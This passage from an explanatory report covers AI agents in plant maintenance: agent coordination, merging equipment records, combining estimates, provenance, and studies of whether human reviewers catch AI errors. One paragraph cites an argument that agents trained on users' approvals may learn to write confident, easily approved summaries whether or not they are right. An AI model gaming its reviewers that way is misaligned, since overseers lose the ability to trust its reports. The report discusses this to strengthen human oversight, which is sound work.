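This is good evidence that agents should not share files without clear ownership. It is weaker evidence for a central coordinator, because the researchers had divided the tasks correctly beforehand. A real coordinator can divide tasks badly or stop working.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment that shows the risk of relying on a coordinator. Researchers deliberately corrupted messages between agents. Agents arranged as equals completed 53% of tasks because the information could take another route, while those arranged in a chain or hierarchy completed about 3%. Across 29,000 runs, 21% of failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

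Sometimes it is best to leave all the planning to one planner. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, and a team of peers scored 75% higher. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. That task came from the game Minecraft, so the figures don't transfer to a plant shutdown, but the result is still a reason to give one planner a tightly linked sequence, such as isolating, draining and opening a vessel.

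Neither experiment measured how easily a person could trace a decision afterwards. A coordinator's log is convenient, but it doesn't show why one team had to give way if it records only the final plan. A contract net can be just as traceable if it keeps the losing bids and the reason for each award. For consensus optimisation, the record must include the cost functions, the weights and the name of whoever approved them.

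An organisation can also mix the two arrangements. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats them as the ends of a scale, with designers choosing how many decisions to delegate. For most plants, a sensible mixture is to let crews bid for independent jobs while one central check enforces the shared constraints. The plant then needs a rule in advance for when that check stops working. The safest rule is usually that crews may finish jobs already under way, but nobody takes more shared equipment out of service until the interface's owner has checked the combined plan by hand.

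## Combining knowledge from several teams and sources

The owner of an interface can check a combined plan only if the records behind it are right. For example, if the mechanical team lists a cooling pump as "CWP-2" and the electrical team lists it as "Pump 2 east", the owner has to know that both names refer to the same machine. Knowledge fusion means combining data, models and judgements from several sources into one estimate or shared record. It covers three tasks, and a person has to check different things in each.

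| Task | Example | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|
| Merging records about the same equipment | Joining a pump's entries in the maintenance, drawing and sensor systems | That the entries describe the same machine, and which source to trust where they differ |
| Combining numerical estimates | Turning two forecasts of a bearing's remaining life into one | Whether the forecasts rest on the same data, and whether each stated uncertainty is realistic |
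| Reconciling expert judgements | Two engineers disagree about how fast a crack will grow | Whether they answered the same question, and what each knows or assumes that the other doesn't |

### Is it the same machine?

In *Automated Consolidation Of Dispersed DSO Data Resources Into A Consistent Digital Twin*, Böhm, Sawicki and colleagues (2026) found two ways that names can mislead in the records of a Swiss electricity distribution company. The same substation had differently formatted names in different systems, and one name could mean the building, a transformer, a busbar (a conductor that several circuits connect to) or a sensor. In one case, measurements from a transformer's low-voltage busbar were assigned to its high-voltage busbar in the simulation model. Technicians rarely notice such problems because they usually work within one system and know from the context what a name means.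 An AI agent that reads several systems at once may lack that context.

Matching software usually gives each pair of records a score. In *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling*, Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues (2026) give identifiers such as equipment tags and serial numbers a weight of 40%, names 30%, other attributes 20% and the type of equipment 10%. The software can merge pairs that score at least 0.85, a person reviews those between 0.60 and 0.85, and the rest stay separate. Conflicting identifiers block an automatic merge, however similar the names are.

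When merged records disagree about a value, the system provisionally uses the most common one, keeps the others with their sources, and never averages numbers. This is a good rule because an average can look like a real value. If one record gives a motor's power as 15 kW and another as 22 kW, the average is 18.5 kW, which is a standard motor size, so it would be easy to miss that it came from neither record.

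The score used to match records ignores missing fields, so a nearly empty record can score highly. In *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), a sparse "bridge" record resembles two restaurants in different cities, and the software can join all three records. In a plant, an old work order for "cooling pump, building 2" could match both pump A and pump B and merge them into one pump. The rule that one of the two must keep running would then be useless. The paper proposes verifying each merge and requiring more confidence when a record has few fields filled in.

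Wrongly merging two machines' records is usually worse than missing a valid merge because it mixes their histories, so somebody must be able to undo it. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) describes a suitable method for customer records after company mergers. Each customer gets one authoritative record, with rules for which source supplies each value and a cross-reference to the original entries. A plant could likewise take motor power from the nameplate and the last service date from the maintenance system.

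### Two teams report 80%

Once the records match, several teams may still give estimates for the same machine. In a hypothetical example, a bearing has a 10% chance of being faulty, based on past experience. Two teams start from that figure, examine the evidence and each report an 80% chance.

Bayes' rule updates a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault. A 10% chance is odds of 1/9, and an 80% chance is odds of 4. Each team's evidence raised the odds from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36, so the evidence was 36 times as likely to appear with a faulty bearing as with a sound one.

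The combined answer depends on how much the second team's evidence adds to the first's:

| Second team's evidence | Combined odds | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first team's | 1/9 × 36 × 36 = 144 | 144/145 = 99.3% |
| Same sensor, but a new analysis that triples the odds | 1/9 × 36 × 3 = 12 | 12/13 = 92.3% |
| Same sensor, nothing new | 1/9 × 36 = 4 | 4/5 = 80% |

"Independent" here means that, for a bearing in a given condition, an error by one team does not make an error by the other more likely. Even if the evidence is independent, multiplying the teams' final odds (4 × 4 = 16, or 94%) is wrong because it counts the 10% starting figure twice. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives a general formula for multiplying reported beliefs in this way and labels it as wrong.

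The difference between 80% and 99.3% can change the decision. Suppose replacing the bearing costs €30,000, and a €2,000 inspection would show whether it is sound. If the bearing is 99.3% likely to be faulty, the inspection would save only about €200 on average in unnecessary replacements, so the plant should skip it. At 80%, it would save €6,000, so the plant should inspect first.

Double counting gets worse when reports circulate. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes "rumor propagation", in which data return to whoever first sent them. If a third team repeats one of the 80% reports and the reviewer counts it as new, the odds rise to 5,184 to 1 and the chance of a fault appears to be 99.98%. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), the only exact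 way to avoid this is to track the pedigree of every piece of information. Before calculating the odds, the reviewer should therefore ask each team which readings it used.

### When nobody knows how much the estimates overlap

Sometimes nobody can answer that question, for example because a supplier won't reveal its data. Covariance intersection is a way to combine numerical estimates whose dependence is unknown. Suppose teams A and B estimate the same quantity as x_A and x_B, with variances P_A and P_B. (The variance is the square of the typical error.) The combined variance P and estimate x are:

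1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × [ω × x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) × x_B/P_B]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the user normally chooses it to minimize P. If the teams estimate several quantities, P_A and P_B become covariance matrices, which also describe how the errors in those quantities vary together. The usual formula for independent estimates is the same but without the weights ω and 1 − ω. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) compares the two formulas for a pair of estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1.

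This caution can lead a plant to replace parts earlier than necessary. Suppose both teams forecast that a bearing will fail in 20 weeks, with a typical error of four weeks, and the plant replaces bearings two typical errors before the forecast date. If the plant treats the forecasts as independent, it calculates a typical error of 2.8 weeks for the combined forecast and replaces the bearing in week 14. With covariance intersection, the typical error stays at four weeks and the plant replaces the bearing in week 12. If the forecasts were independent, this wastes about two weeks of bearing life. But if both teams made the same error, waiting until week 14 would raise the chance of failure before replacement from about 2% to nearly 8%, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

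For a single quantity, covariance intersection is never more precise than the better of the two estimates. It helps more when each team is more precise about a different quantity. If team A knows a crack's length to within 1 mm and its depth to within 2 mm, and team B the reverse, the combined error is about 1.3 mm for both length and depth. If the estimates were independent, the combined error would be about 0.9 mm.

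Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) prove in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* that no other linear rule gives a smaller uncertainty than covariance intersection while remaining safe for every possible dependence between the estimates. The proof assumes that neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, and that neither team understates its uncertainty. Covariance intersection therefore cannot correct a sensor that always reads low, and it gives too much weight to an overconfident team's estimate. If staff at the plant know which parts of the evidence are independent, the method Funk and colleagues describe can recover some of the lost precision.

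### Linking equipment, sensors, failures and work orders

A reviewer has to follow evidence across several systems to find out what it has in common. A knowledge graph makes this easier by storing things as nodes and the relationships between them as labelled links. For example, pump A "has sensor" V-12, sensor V-12 "monitors" bearing wear, and work order 4711 "is for" pump A. Software follows these links to find the work orders that came after a bearing alarm, instead of searching through documents.

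In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested such a graph on 139 tasks from AssetOpsBench, the maintenance benchmark by Patel and colleagues. They loaded the benchmark's records into a graph of 12,647 nodes, including 11 chillers, 110 sensors, 12 failure modes and 6,256 events. The language model only had to translate each question into a database query, which the graph software then ran, whereas in the original benchmark it had to find and interpret the data itself.

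| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Language model with documents (published result) | 65% |
| Language model with the graph, first version of the instructions | 55% |
| Language model with the graph, final instructions | 82–83% |
| Answer routines written in advance, no language model | 99% |

The 99% figure is weak evidence about AI, because the researchers wrote the routines for these types of question, and 53 of the 139 answers did not use the graph at all. The rise from 65% to 83% is also less impressive than it looks, because the two figures come from different scoring methods. On the benchmark's own scale, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 with the graph against a published 0.65 without it, and a different AI model judged the answers. Its score for retrieving the right data was lower with the graph, at 0.51 against 0.77. The researchers attribute this to questions that need a forecast instead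 of stored data.

The researchers ran each test once, on clean data and with their own graph database, and did not compare it with an ordinary relational database. A graph probably helps with counting events and tracing connections, but by less than the headline figure. The instructions also matter. The first version of them left out the real names of the data fields, and adding these raised the pass rate on questions about failure modes from 30% to 93%.

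Most plants would have to build their graph from much messier material. Nurjahan and colleagues had three small language models extract equipment and dependencies from documents about nine gas, water and electricity projects. The models found 197 of the 284 items that people had listed, but only 7% of their proposals matched the list. They got one of the 102 dependencies completely right. The matching was strict enough to treat "waste water treatment plant" and "wastewater treatment plant" as different, and larger models would probably do better. A person should still approve links that affect safety before an agent relies on them.

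### How provenance exposes bad evidence

Provenance is the record of where data or a conclusion came from and what it was derived from. In *Plant Memory*, Raj (2026) attaches provenance to every fact in a maintenance graph. The record for a fact such as "this work order concerns bearing wear" includes its source text, the extraction method, a confidence score, and the name of anyone who has verified it.

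The table shows how such a record can expose common errors, using invented examples.

| Error | Example | What the provenance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong match | Pump B's vibration readings appear under pump A | The original sensor record names pump B |
| Outdated manual | An agent takes a greasing interval from a 2015 manual | The plant installed a different motor in 2022 |
| Different units | A vibration reading of 0.3 seems far below the limit of 7.1 mm/s | The sensor reports inches per second, so the reading is 7.6 mm/s |
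| Different names | "Seized bearing" and "brg jam" count as two kinds of failure | The technicians' original words describe the same failure |
| Recycled AI summary | An agent cites a work order and a summary of it as two sources | Both lead back to the same technician's note |

Recycled summaries are especially easy to miss because each new document looks like fresh evidence. For example, a technician writes "maybe misalignment", an AI summary shortens this to "cause: misalignment", and a later agent finds two documents that agree. The same evidence is then counted twice, as with the two bearing reports, and the summary has also dropped the technician's doubt. Reviewers should therefore count original observations instead of documents.

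Labeling AI-written material also helps. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's graph had no information on ten types of equipment, a language model added likely failure modes and the sensors that could detect them. All 201 new nodes carried the tag "LLM-derived". Another language model judged answers based on these nodes adequate for 72 of 88 questions, so a reviewer has good reason to treat such facts differently from measurements. The tag needs to stay with the fact when someone copies it into a report.

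Asking a second AI model to read the same record does not create new evidence, so Nurjahan and colleagues count agreement between models separately from the number of supporting records. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain how agreement can mislead in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.25, about what they measured for models' written answers, this rises to 3.25%. Choosing models from different developers may help only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

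Provenance cannot show that the original observation was correct, because readings from a badly calibrated sensor can be fully documented. The provenance trail also ends wherever somebody retypes a figure without its source or the plant has deleted the original reading.

### Showing disagreement, and when to give one figure

Even when the records are sound, experts can disagree. In an illustrative case, two engineers assess a cracked pump shaft. One puts the chance of failure before the next planned shutdown at 5%, and the other at 60%. Stopping the pump now would cost €35,000 and a failure would cost €100,000, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 35%. The average of the two estimates is 32.5%, which suggests leaving the pump running.

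The reviewer instead asks both engineers for their reasons. The engineer who said 5% assumed that the pump would keep its present speed, while the one who said 60% had heard that production might speed it up in March. The production manager thinks the increase is 70% likely. If each engineer is right about their own case, the chance of failure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%, and the pump should stop. Postponing the speed increase would be a cheaper option, which averaging the two estimates would have hidden.

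Fields that rely heavily on expert judgement have reached similar conclusions. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, on river restoration, notes that differing judgements may reflect different schools of thought and may be best analysed separately. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* notes that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that it is right. In *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, a European food safety assessment, the organisers told the group that a consensus is not an average. They invited the experts whose estimates deviated most to explain their reasoning, then let everyone revise their figures.

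Disagreement between programs can also help direct human review. Raj compared fixed rules with a language model for extracting facts from 400 synthetic work orders. When the model could overrule the rules, accuracy on 28 diagnostic questions fell from 82% to 75%. One cause was that the model took the label "Preventive" literally and discarded 99 mislabelled failures. The drop was only two questions, and the rules had an advantage because their vocabulary was written alongside the test data. Still, Raj's final system makes good use of a reviewer's time. When the two disagree, it keeps the rule's answer, lowers its confidence score and moves the fact up the queue for human review.

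Sometimes a single figure is necessary. A plant can't rank 1,000 pumps for inspection with two competing probabilities for each, and *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* notes that a larger model often needs one distribution as its input. When estimates are combined, the reviewer should see the individual estimates beside the result, along with the method used to combine them and the name of whoever chose it. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, an assessment of the chemical bisphenol A in food, presents both an average and the range of expert opinion.

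The reviewer doesn't always have to settle the disagreement. If an inspection is worth its cost whenever the chance of failure is above 4%, it is justified whether the estimate is 5% or 60%.

### Sharing models but not data

A wind farm owner may have seen too few gearbox failures to train a good model, while competitors with more failures won't share their records. In federated learning, each company trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them and returns an improved model, and the cycle repeats. The changes can still reveal something about the underlying records, so the companies may need further protection.

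A reviewer can then trace a forecast's sources only as far as the company's boundary, because nobody there can look up the failures behind it. Two owners who get the same forecast from the shared model don't have two independent opinions. Each owner should test the model on its own past failures before relying on it, since a model that works on one type of turbine may do badly on another.

Companies can also share estimates instead of models. The 2025 proof by Trumpf and colleagues extends the guarantee for covariance intersection to cases where each party estimates only some of the quantities. A manufacturer that tracks gearbox wear could therefore combine its estimate with one from an owner who tracks both gearbox and bearing wear. They could do this without revealing their data, but each would have to trust the other's stated uncertainty.

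## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person reviewing a design, a recommendation or a merged record and deciding whether to accept it. The protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewer finds, which researchers have measured in several experiments, though seldom with experienced engineers.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

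According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person's oversight is effective only if it meets four conditions. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | What it means | How a pump reviewer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | The crew starts work before the review is finished |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise a problem | The screen shows a summary but no readings |
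| Self-control | The person is in command of their own actions, for example not exhausted | The review comes at the end of a 12-hour shift |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | The plant pays a bonus for clearing the queue |

A reviewer needs enough time to meet the second condition, although the list does not include time. Someone with one minute for a six-minute check has formal access to the readings but cannot examine them properly.

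Formal power can also have little effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. This is the reverse of the scapegoat problem, and the same reviewer can face both. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less responsible for causing a crash. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call a person who only approves predetermined decisions a "veneer" of oversight. They want organisations to explain how the arrangement lets the person exercise control. The EU AI Act sets much the same conditions for employers, but meeting them on paper does not show that a reviewer finds errors.

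### Inspectors and factory workers

In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) gave 70 trainee inspectors a report on flaws in a weld and asked them to check it against seven images. The work was part of a project on storing spent nuclear fuel. The trainees thought software had produced the report, but Bertović had written it and planted seven errors. The report omitted three flaws, gave the wrong size for two and listed two that did not exist.

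The 68 trainees in the final analysis accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, and all of them accepted at least one. They did worst on the flaws missing from the report, accepting an average of 1.75 of the three omissions. In addition, 71% changed at least one size that was correct in the report. Half the trainees had read that the software was "almost always correct" and half that it was not always correct, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the software.

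The experiment had no group working without the report, so it cannot show how many errors came from relying on the report. The trainees were also new to this kind of analysis and had only half an hour of training for it. Bertović describes an older experiment that included a comparison group. Non-pilots flying a simulator detected 97% of what they should have when they had no automated aid, but only 59% when they had one.

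Factory workers at Siemens did much better. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had the workers of one shift judge 200 images of electronic products each. An AI system gave every product a quality score from 0 to 100. The experiment randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the system had detected a possible defect.

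| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of the results for faulty and sound products) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective products found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Correct AI predictions overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |

Even without heatmaps, the workers overruled most of the AI's mistakes. But they also overruled so many correct predictions that the factory would have done better to use the AI alone. The workers could check a highlighted spot in seconds by comparing it with a picture of a faultless product, but an engineer cannot check a fatigue calculation that way.

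The same paper reports a similar test with 113 US radiologists looking for lesions on chest X-rays. Heatmaps made them more accurate overall, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions (50.8%) than those who saw only the score (57.7%).

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), participants looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds with help from a simulated AI system. Highlights made them faster, but they made more mistakes when the highlight marked a sound area and the fault was elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that they then spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. An inspector who sees marks on a thermographic image runs the same risk.

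### Designers, developers and graders

Studies of engineering design have had mixed results. In an experiment that Zhang, Raina and colleagues report in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, AI at first helped low-performing teams but hurt high-performing ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, which covers tests with truss bridges, attributes the harm to overload and misplaced confidence. It also reports that people often blamed themselves for the AI's poor advice and so kept following it. However, a large experiment in *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* found that teams coordinated and communicated better with AI assistance when the interface suited them. All of these studies concern AI as a teammate during design rather than people reviewing a finished proposal.

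Software developers already review agents' work every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them and found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, plan the task with the agent, watch it work, and review the result. They rarely watched in real time, partly because they split the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. They discussed review most. One developer said of agent-written code, "my understanding of it is very surface level", and every correction meant reviewing the code again, because the agent might have changed something else.

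The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Each one has a likely counterpart in engineering, which the right-hand column suggests.

| Developers' shortcut | Engineering counterpart |
|---|---|
| Approving the agent's plan and assuming that the agent followed it | Approving the specification and only glancing at the design |
| Trusting code that passes its tests | Trusting a design that passes every code check, though a load case is missing |
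| Skimming for anything odd | Looking at the summary drawing but not the joints |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar fields | A structural engineer accepting the AI's figures for soil strength |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The interviews can't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most had experience and resources that a small engineering firm would lack.

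Reviewers may also misunderstand their task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer themselves, could not finish, and felt frustrated or useless. They found it more satisfying to look for the system's weak points or protect students close to failing.

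This study did not measure errors either, and grading is very different from engineering. Regrading made sense because a fresh answer is the most independent check, but the participants didn't have enough time for it. Two of the four groups designed screens without an "accept" button for each answer, so that overseers would not feel obliged to grade every one. An employer should say which items need a full independent check and which need only a quick look, and allow enough time for both.

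### Do AI agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues in four steps that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they gradually lose the skill to judge it. Finally, if developers train the next version of an agent on users' approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not they are right.

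The paper draws on research by others and reports no experiment of its own. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the interview study with developers, so the two sources are not entirely independent. The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user is expected to authorise.

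Several studies outside engineering suggest that the argument is too pessimistic about a single review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked legal cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), software testers found more defects with AI help, and did best when they also received background knowledge about the game. But their accuracy dropped when the AI described something wrongly.

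The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the others used online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

But a higher average can hide a failure to catch the AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain too small to rule out chance.

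The first half of the argument, about inattention, therefore holds only in some settings, depending on how easily people can check the answer and whether they have a reason to. Experiments like the one at Siemens, where each worker had 35 minutes, are too short to test the second half, about losing skill.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps catch errors | Main drawback |
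|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Fairly good, but mostly from outside engineering | Takes almost as long as working without AI |
| Explanations | Mixed; good where people can check them quickly | A wrong explanation misdirects attention |
| Displayed uncertainty | Mixed | Useless if the figures are wrong |
| Checklists | Weak | People skip steps |
| A second reviewer | Limited | Uses many more hours |
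| Rotation | A proposal without a direct test | More handovers |
| Practice without AI | A proposal, with a small test of training with feedback | Takes time from other work |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they make their own decision before seeing it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a recommendation shifted how much evidence people needed before saying yes, an effect that did not show in their overall performance.

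An easier version is to show the evidence but withhold the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict would have been right. Where it would have been wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not lower their accuracy. A maintenance system could likewise show the readings and similar past failures, and reveal its diagnosis only after the reviewer has entered their own.

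Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise, as *Trusting the Tool* also notes. The heatmaps at Siemens fit this rule. For a pump, "the drive's output has not changed for two hours" is a useful explanation because the reviewer can check the output. "The pattern resembles sensor drift" is useful only if the system also suggests a test.

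In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence improved people's performance, although some participants did not know whether to believe the figures. Asking people to report their own confidence did not help. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), displaying uncertainty made participants less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence may be the right reaction to an uncertain forecast, but it does not show that they made better decisions.

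The trainee inspectors had a short written procedure listing every step, much like a checklist. Screen recordings of 44 of them show that only 39% measured all 36 real flaws. Those who accepted more of the missing flaws had also measured less. A checklist should therefore require a result, such as the measured length, instead of a tick.

In two further experiments, Bertović found no sign that two reviewers leave the work to each other, which is the usual worry about adding a second one. Inspectors who expected a colleague to repeat the check tried as hard as those working alone, and second inspectors who heard that the first was highly experienced did better. Most participants were again trainees doing an artificial task, and Bertović warns of limitations in the method.

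The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving a work order takes one click but rejecting it takes a page of explanation, the form encourages approval. A better form asks for a short reason in both cases.

### Two hundred recommendations a day

In a hypothetical maintenance office, an AI system makes 200 recommendations a day, and each takes six minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. Three reviewers would each need six hours and 40 minutes, with no time to phone a technician or visit a machine. One reviewer working the same hours would have two minutes per recommendation.

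If 5% of 200 daily recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, they stop six a day and miss four. Over a year of 250 working days, they miss 1,000 wrong recommendations.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the general formula, which applies equally to people and to AI checkers:

chance of a false acceptance = chance that the output is wrong × chance that the checker accepts a wrong output

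If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer misses 40% of those, the errors that get through make up 2% of all recommendations (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). The reviewer's miss rate needs measuring separately because overall accuracy can hide it. A reviewer who approves everything unread catches no errors but is still right 95% of the time, while one who catches 60% of the errors and never rejects a correct recommendation is right 98% of the time.

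The office could halve the number of errors that get past reviewers by halving the system's error rate or by raising the catch rate to 80%. But the errors a more accurate system still makes may be harder to see. If only five recommendations a day are wrong and reviewers catch 20% of them, four still get past.

There is some evidence that hard-to-see errors are common. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested how well AI models write mechanical simulations. Averaged over the eight best open-weight models, 9.9% of tasks produced a simulation that did not run properly, and 17.1% produced one that ran but contained a hard-to-detect physical or geometric error. Nearly two-thirds of the failures therefore came without an obvious warning.

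An office with one reviewer should reduce the number of reviews rather than the time spent on each. In 400 minutes, that person can properly review 66 recommendations. The office could limit the system to 66 recommendations in that time, or let it carry out low-risk jobs by itself and have the reviewer check a random sample. The harm from rushing reviews is hard to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may vary by task.

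### Why approval and override rates prove little

Managers can easily count how often reviewers reject recommendations, but this override rate doesn't measure whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose Reviewer A and Reviewer B each see the same 200 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. A rejects the ten wrong ones, while B rejects ten correct ones and approves every error. Both have an override rate of 5%.

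*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of industrial decision support, notes that no acceptance rate is right in itself. Its signs of excessive reliance include accepting a larger share of suggestions than the system gets right, and accepting wrong suggestions at a higher rate than correct ones. B doesn't show the first sign, because B accepts 95% of suggestions and the system is right 95% of the time. But B does show the second, accepting all the wrong suggestions and only 180 of the 190 correct ones. A manager can check for the second sign only after finding out which suggestions were wrong.

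Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 5% to 1%, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have given up challenging it. Review times can help a little in telling which. If reviewers spend less time on each case while the cases become more complex, someone should find out why.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

A plant can measure its reviewers' catch rate by giving them recommendations that contain known errors. These must never reach real equipment, so the test needs safeguards:

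1. Someone who does not review recommendations copies past cases with known answers and changes one thing in each. The changes should resemble the system's real errors, including omissions.
2. Each copy carries a code that reviewers can't see. The software that releases work orders and drawings blocks anything with this code. Staff test the block before using any planted errors.
3. The copies join the normal queue, under normal deadlines. Reviewers know that the plant runs such tests but not which cases are planted.
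4. As soon as a reviewer decides, the screen reveals the test, so that nobody orders a part or calls a crew.
5. At the end of each day, the person running the test accounts for every copy and removes it from the maintenance records and from any data used to train the system.

The plant should test emergency decisions in a separate training system, because even a brief false alarm could distract people from a real one. It should also show reviewers enough correct cases to count wrongful rejections. Otherwise a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting everything.

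Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved this figure. Wilson's formula works well for small samples. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number planted and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 63% to 90%. In an office with ten wrong recommendations a day, reviewers could therefore be missing one to nearly four of them. Catching 96 of 120 would narrow the interval to between 72% and 86%. At one planted error each working day, a test with 30 errors takes six weeks and one with 120 takes 24 weeks.

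The share of planted errors in a test matters because people search harder when they expect to find something. Bertović notes this problem in earlier studies of breast X-rays, where half the images showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. A test in which half the recommendations are wrong would probably overstate how well reviewers do when 5% are wrong. The test also covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought to plant.

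*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them, but warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working towards the measure. If reviewers can lose a bonus for missing a planted error, they will have good reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones. The test results should lead to changes in training, breaks or workload.

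### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. Engineers who only approve pipe layouts may eventually lose the ability to recognise a bad one. New engineers may never develop it, because much of their training has traditionally been the routine work that AI now does.

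Evidence that engineers lose skill when they use AI is still thin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on skill loss in several fields, users' own accounts, and early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this evidence shows how much skill an engineer loses on the job, such as a pump specialist who has spent two years approving work orders.

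Long experience does not fully protect reviewers either. EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly for both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. An earlier mammography study, cited by Müller and colleagues, found that computer prompts helped weaker readers but made the best ones worse. Zhang and colleagues' design teams showed a similar pattern. A firm should therefore not assume that its best engineers can safely work without other checks.

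Regular practice without AI is a reasonable precaution. For example, an engineer could diagnose one case in 20 from the raw readings before the system gives its answer. The firm could also use these cases to check whether unaided performance is declining, which it cannot learn from assisted work.

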